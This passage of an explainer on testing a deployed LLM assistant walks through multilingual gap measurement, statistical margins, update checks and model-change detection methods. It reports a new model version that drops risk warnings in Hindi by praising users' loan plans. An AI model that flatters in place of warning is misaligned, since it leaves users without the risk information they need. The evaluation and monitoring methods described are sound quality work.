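Every question goes through the complete product, with the same system prompt, settings and any customer data that the live assistant would use. Sending only the questions to the supplier's model would be simpler, but the results might not apply to what users receive.

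*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's preferences depend on the task it is given. Five models chose between two options, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has "better vibes".

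For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), rewording the question in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the randomness setting in 8 of 150 (5%). The researchers used a 5% threshold, so chance alone would make about 5% of comparisons significant. The randomness setting therefore had no visible effect. Perhaps three of the 22 differences between tasks are also due to chance, but the effect of changing the task is still large.

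In a second experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as receiving $10,000, saving 100 dogs and curing Alzheimer's disease. Trhlik and colleagues used the choices to calculate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. The overall ranking of outcomes was nearly the same in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rates in any two contexts typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was especially inconsistent about money, and gave more weight to debts when it was writing a Reddit post.

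These results only indirectly support testing with the real prompt, because the researchers used English questions, forced choices and writing tasks, and didn't test a company's system prompt. When they had nine models write freely, the emotions and personality traits in the texts differed very little from the baseline. But the country experiment shows that a bare question isn't a neutral starting point, since with no stated task, all five models favoured rich countries more than they did on average across the five contexts.

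The firm also leaves the model's randomness at its normal level. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to get steadier scores, because this can change what the test measures. Suppose the live assistant names the main risk in 60% of its answers to a question. With the randomness turned off, it might name the risk every time, and the firm would record 100% even though four in ten users who ask that question don't get the warning.

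### Step 3: Measure the noise floor and the gaps

The firm collects five answers to each question in each language, or 4,000 in total. An LLM judge scores them, and fluent speakers check a sample in every language to correct for the judge's errors. A question's score in one language is the share of its five answers that name the main risk.

To find the noise floor, the firm collects five more English answers to every item. In this example, 95% of such repeats would differ from the first round by less than 2.5 points. The gaps between languages are as follows.

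| Language | Names the main risk | Gap to English | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | | |
| German | 79% | 1 point | ±4.2 |
| Arabic | 73% | 7 points | ±5.3 |
| Hindi | 68% | 12 points | ±5.5 |

The margins come from a *paired* comparison, which uses the difference between the two languages on each item. If *sᵢ* is the score on item *i*, then

*dᵢ* = *sᵢ*(English) − *sᵢ*(Hindi)

The gap is the average of these differences. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the margin is

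1.96 × 0.4 / √200 ≈ 0.055

The Hindi gap is therefore 12 points, plus or minus 5.5, or somewhere between 6.5 and 17.5 points.

This margin of 5.5 points is larger than the noise floor because it allows for the chance that another 200 questions would have shown a larger or smaller gap. The noise floor covers only repeats of the same 200 questions. Users will ask other questions, and the gap varies between them. Hindi answers may be as good as English ones on credit cards but much worse on business loans.

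Miller recommends pairing because some questions are easy in any language and others are hard in all of them. A paired comparison removes the effect of this shared difficulty. In this example, treating the English and Hindi scores as unrelated samples would increase the margin from 5.5 to about 6.5 points. Pairing requires no extra data, as the firm has already asked the same questions in both languages.

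Collecting more answers per item also narrows the margin, but only up to a point. Suppose the variance of the differences is 0.12 + 0.2/*K*, where *K* is the number of answers per item in each language. The 0.12 is real variation between items, which repetition can't remove. With one answer each, the margin would be 7.8 points. Five answers would reduce it to 5.5, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 4.8. Writing 200 more items and collecting five answers to each would reduce it to 3.9.

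The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the firm had written 50 situations and made four slightly different versions of each, a model that misses the risk in one version would probably miss it in the others. In the worst case, the 200 items would give only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the margin would double to 11 points. Miller shows how to correct for such groups and reports that, on a mathematics test with each question translated into several languages, the correction almost doubled the standard error. The firm would need the same correction if it combined its 800 questions into one overall score.

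Before running the test, the firm can calculate how small a gap it is likely to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, the gap must be at least

δ = 2.8 × SD / √*n*

With 200 items and a standard deviation of 0.4, δ is about 8 points. Detecting a 4-point gap as reliably would take about 780 items.

The firm also decided in advance that it would accept a gap of up to 5 points. The whole range for Hindi is above this limit, so that gap needs fixing. In Arabic, the true gap could be from 1.7 to 12.3 points, so the firm needs more items to tell whether it is acceptable. German is the least urgent of the three. Its estimated gap is only 1 point, but the range extends to 5.2, so the firm can't quite rule out a gap that is too large.

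### Step 4: Check an update in every language

While the firm is working on the Hindi gap, the supplier releases a new version of the model. The firm tests the new version on the same items with the same system prompt.

| Language | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| German | 79% | 80% | +1 |
| Arabic | 73% | 72% | −1 |
| Hindi | 68% | 62% | −6 |
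| Average | 75% | 74% | −1 |

A firm that tested only in English would have approved the update, since the English score went up. The average across languages wouldn't have raised much concern either, because small gains in English and German offset half of the loss in Hindi and Arabic.

The gap between English and Hindi has grown from 12 points to 20. To check whether this could be chance, the firm again works item by item, subtracting each item's old gap from its new one. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.5 / √200, or about 7 points. The increase of 8 points is therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 15 points.

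A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that anybody is worse off. If English had improved by 8 points and Hindi had stayed at 68%, the gap would have widened just as much without harming Hindi speakers. So the firm also checks the fall in Hindi. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the fall is 6 points, plus or minus 5.5, so Hindi speakers seem to be getting worse advice from the new version.

The firm measures nine other behaviours, such as whether the answer gives a next step and whether it refuses to help. Ten behaviours in four languages make 40 comparisons between the old and new versions. Testing each at the 5% level will produce about two false alarms on average even if nothing has changed. If the comparisons were independent, there would be an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). An employee who looks through all 40 results and reports the most alarming one will therefore usually have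 something to report, even when the update changed nothing.

A simple protection, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 40 must meet a threshold of 0.125%. This makes false alarms rare but also hides real changes. The margin on the widening Hindi gap would grow from 7 points to more than 11, so the firm would dismiss an 8-point increase.

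The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which Trhlik and colleagues use for some of their results, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results instead of trying to prevent every one. The tester sorts the 40 *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one for which

*p* ≤ 0.05 × rank / 40

The tester then flags that result and every result before it. The widening gap has a *p*-value of about 0.024, so the tester would flag it only if nearly half of the comparisons had *p*-values at least as low.

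The firm avoids much of this problem by choosing its most important comparisons before the test. It had already decided that the update must not widen the gap between English and any other language in warnings about the main risk, so it has three comparisons to correct for instead of 40. The firm uses the remaining results to decide where to look next, and retests any surprising ones with new items.

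Even the Hindi result, at p = 0.024, narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three comparisons. The firm could write another 200 items and test again, but if the gap has widened by 8 points, 200 new items have only a 62% chance of showing it at the 5% level. A second test that finds nothing would therefore be weak evidence that the update is safe. Combining the old and new items works better, because 400 items reduce the margin of error to about 5 points. In the meantime the firm stays on the old version, since a two-week delay does less harm than bad advice about loans.

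### Step 5: Watch the live product

The firm can postpone the update because its requests name a pinned version of the model, but the supplier will eventually retire that version. On the day it adopts a version, the firm should record the retirement date, if the supplier has announced one, and plan backwards from it. Testing four languages, finding a remedy and testing again might take two months. If the firm starts a week before the deadline, it may have to accept the 62%.

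Customers can't assume that a pinned version stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that suppliers may change their hardware or software, respond to new jailbreaks, or save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

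A model's name can even keep working after the host has replaced the model. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced the change in its public changelog, but a customer who only checked that the old name still worked would have missed it.

The firm therefore sends the same 25 of its items every day and collects four answers to each in every language, which gives 100 answers per language. Because the questions never change, the daily score varies only by chance when the product is stable. In Hindi, its standard deviation is about 3.5 points.

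A 5% threshold would be far too sensitive for a daily test. With four languages and 365 days, it would cause about 73 false alarms a year, and employees would soon stop investigating them. If the firm waits for a score three standard deviations from normal, it can expect about four. But the Hindi score would then have to fall by more than 10 points in a day to raise an alarm, so a 6-point fall like the one in the update would usually go unnoticed. The firm therefore also checks the weekly average, which has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so a lasting fall of 6 points is well past the three-standard-deviation limit.

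### Tests for a changed model

The daily questions measure the behaviour the firm cares about, but they need many answers and a judge. Researchers have developed other tests that compare raw output and can show that a model has changed, even when nobody knows which behaviour to look for.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that is a good starting point. It compares two batches of answers to the same prompts. For an open-weight model, one batch can come from the published model and the other from the supplier. The firm's supplier doesn't publish its model, so the firm compares today's answers with those it saved when it approved the version.

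The test first measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they contain the same token. If *A* is the average number of matches between two answers to the same prompt, the test statistic is

*D* = *A*(old, old) + *A*(new, new) − 2*A*(old, new)

Suppose two old answers match at 12 of their first 50 positions on average, and so do two new answers. If an old and a new answer also match at 12, *D* is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the batches look alike. If they match at only 9, *D* is 6. (Gao and colleagues rescale the counts but use the same principle.) *D* is a form of *maximum mean discrepancy*, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

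To check whether *D* could be due to chance, the tester mixes the two batches, splits them at random into two new batches and calculates *D* again, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 1% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the *p*-value is 0.01.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at detecting slight reductions in numerical precision. It almost always detected the substitution of a completely different model, but it detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

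They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced answers that differed significantly from those of the models Meta had published. Some differences were as large as those expected from substituting another model. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no tested company knew the results before publication.

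A significant result shows that something has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause or show that users are worse off. The test can also miss a change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to companies that resell access to other firms' models, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave answers significantly different from the official ones on two sets of questions. But the paper warns that passing doesn't certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the questions in the sample. For the same reason, the firm needs prompts in Arabic and Hindi. Gao and colleagues took their text-continuation prompts from Wikipedia in five European languages, and a new filter on Arabic messages wouldn't affect any of those prompts.

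Another test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), is designed to catch suppliers that try to avoid detection. A dishonest supplier could recognise test questions and send only those to the right model, so the test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. However, the tester has to run a trusted copy of the model, so the method is unsuitable for a firm that rents a closed one.

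Later work has concentrated on reducing the cost, so that customers can test every hour. The following figures assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Test | What the customer has to see | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Whole answers | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the likeliest first tokens | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token only | $2.20 |

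Log-probability tracking is very simple. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over many requests. It can detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these probabilities.

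Researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. Nearly all affected open-weight models. The 19 OpenAI services showed none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, compared with about six expected at the average rate. This suggests some suppliers keep their models much steadier than others. But the researchers couldn't confirm most of the changes, because the suppliers they contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't discuss the details.

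The border-input test needs only the model's answers. A *border input* is a prompt for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely output. Even with the randomness turned off, the model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other because of tiny variations in the computation. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then always produces the same token. Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers.

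Suppose the firm has five border inputs and sends each three times. If the model hasn't changed, an input produces the same token all three times with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%. The chance that all five do so is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so fifteen one-word answers can provide strong evidence of a change.

In a 23-day trial on 53 services, this method found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's announced replacement of the Mistral model, which confirms that the test can detect a real change in a live service. The other seven had no direct confirmation. The method doesn't work on every service, since the researchers could find border inputs for only 78% of the services in a larger sample.

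The firm runs the border-input test every hour and its 25 questions every day. If the border-input test raises an alarm, the firm immediately repeats the 25 questions, and if those scores have moved too, it runs all 200 items. Most alarms should end after the repeat, because a test that can detect one step of training will also detect many changes that make no difference to anyone asking about a loan.

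### Step 6: Choose a remedy and test again

The additional items confirm that the new version gives worse warnings in Hindi, and the supplier will retire the old one in three months. The firm first checks that nobody has changed its system prompt. It then reads the Hindi answers that omitted the main risk and finds that most of them praise the user's plan and suggest small improvements. Few contain false information or refuse to help, so the new version probably omits the warning because it tends to answer in an encouraging tone.

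It has four possible remedies:

- **Change the prompt.** The firm can add the instruction "Name the most serious risk before any praise." This takes minutes and applies to all four languages.
- **Add examples.** The prompt can include two model answers in Hindi that state a serious risk politely and clearly. They show the assistant how to do both, but they make every request longer and may lead it to copy their wording.
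- **Use another version.** The firm can keep the old version until it retires, or try a different model. A different model may fix the Hindi answers and cause new problems elsewhere, so it needs the whole procedure from step 2 onwards.
- **Report the fault to the supplier.** Only the supplier can retrain the model. A useful report contains the exact version name, the dates, the failed Hindi items with their English counterparts, and the scores with their margins.

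The firm sends the report straight away but doesn't wait for the result. It tries the instruction first, then adds the Hindi examples.

| Language | New version | With the instruction | With the instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| German | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Arabic | 72% | 77% | 78% |
| Hindi | 62% | 73% | 83% |

The instruction alone raises the Hindi score by 11 points but leaves the gap at 12 points, where it started. Adding the examples reduces the gap to 2 points. The firm tests on items it hasn't used before, because it wrote the instruction and the examples after reading the earlier failures. Testing on the old items might only measure how well it had fixed those particular answers.

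The firm also repeats the other nine measurements in all four languages and finds that the share of German answers that suggest a next step has fallen from 90% to 78%. German answers were already direct, and with the new instruction many describe the danger at length and then stop. The firm adds "then explain what the user can do about it" and tests everything again. If it had tested only Hindi, it would have improved the product for Hindi speakers without noticing that it had made it worse for German speakers.

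The remaining gap between Hindi and English is 2 points, but with 200 items the margin of error is 5.5 points, so the true gap could still be above the firm's limit of 5. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't yet show that the assistant is equally good in both languages. With 800 items, the margin would be 2.8 points, and if the gap stayed at 2 points, the top of the range would fall to 4.8. The firm can release the improved prompt before then, because it is clearly better for Hindi speakers than the alternative, and add new items each month until it has enough. Arabic still needs work, at 7 points below English.
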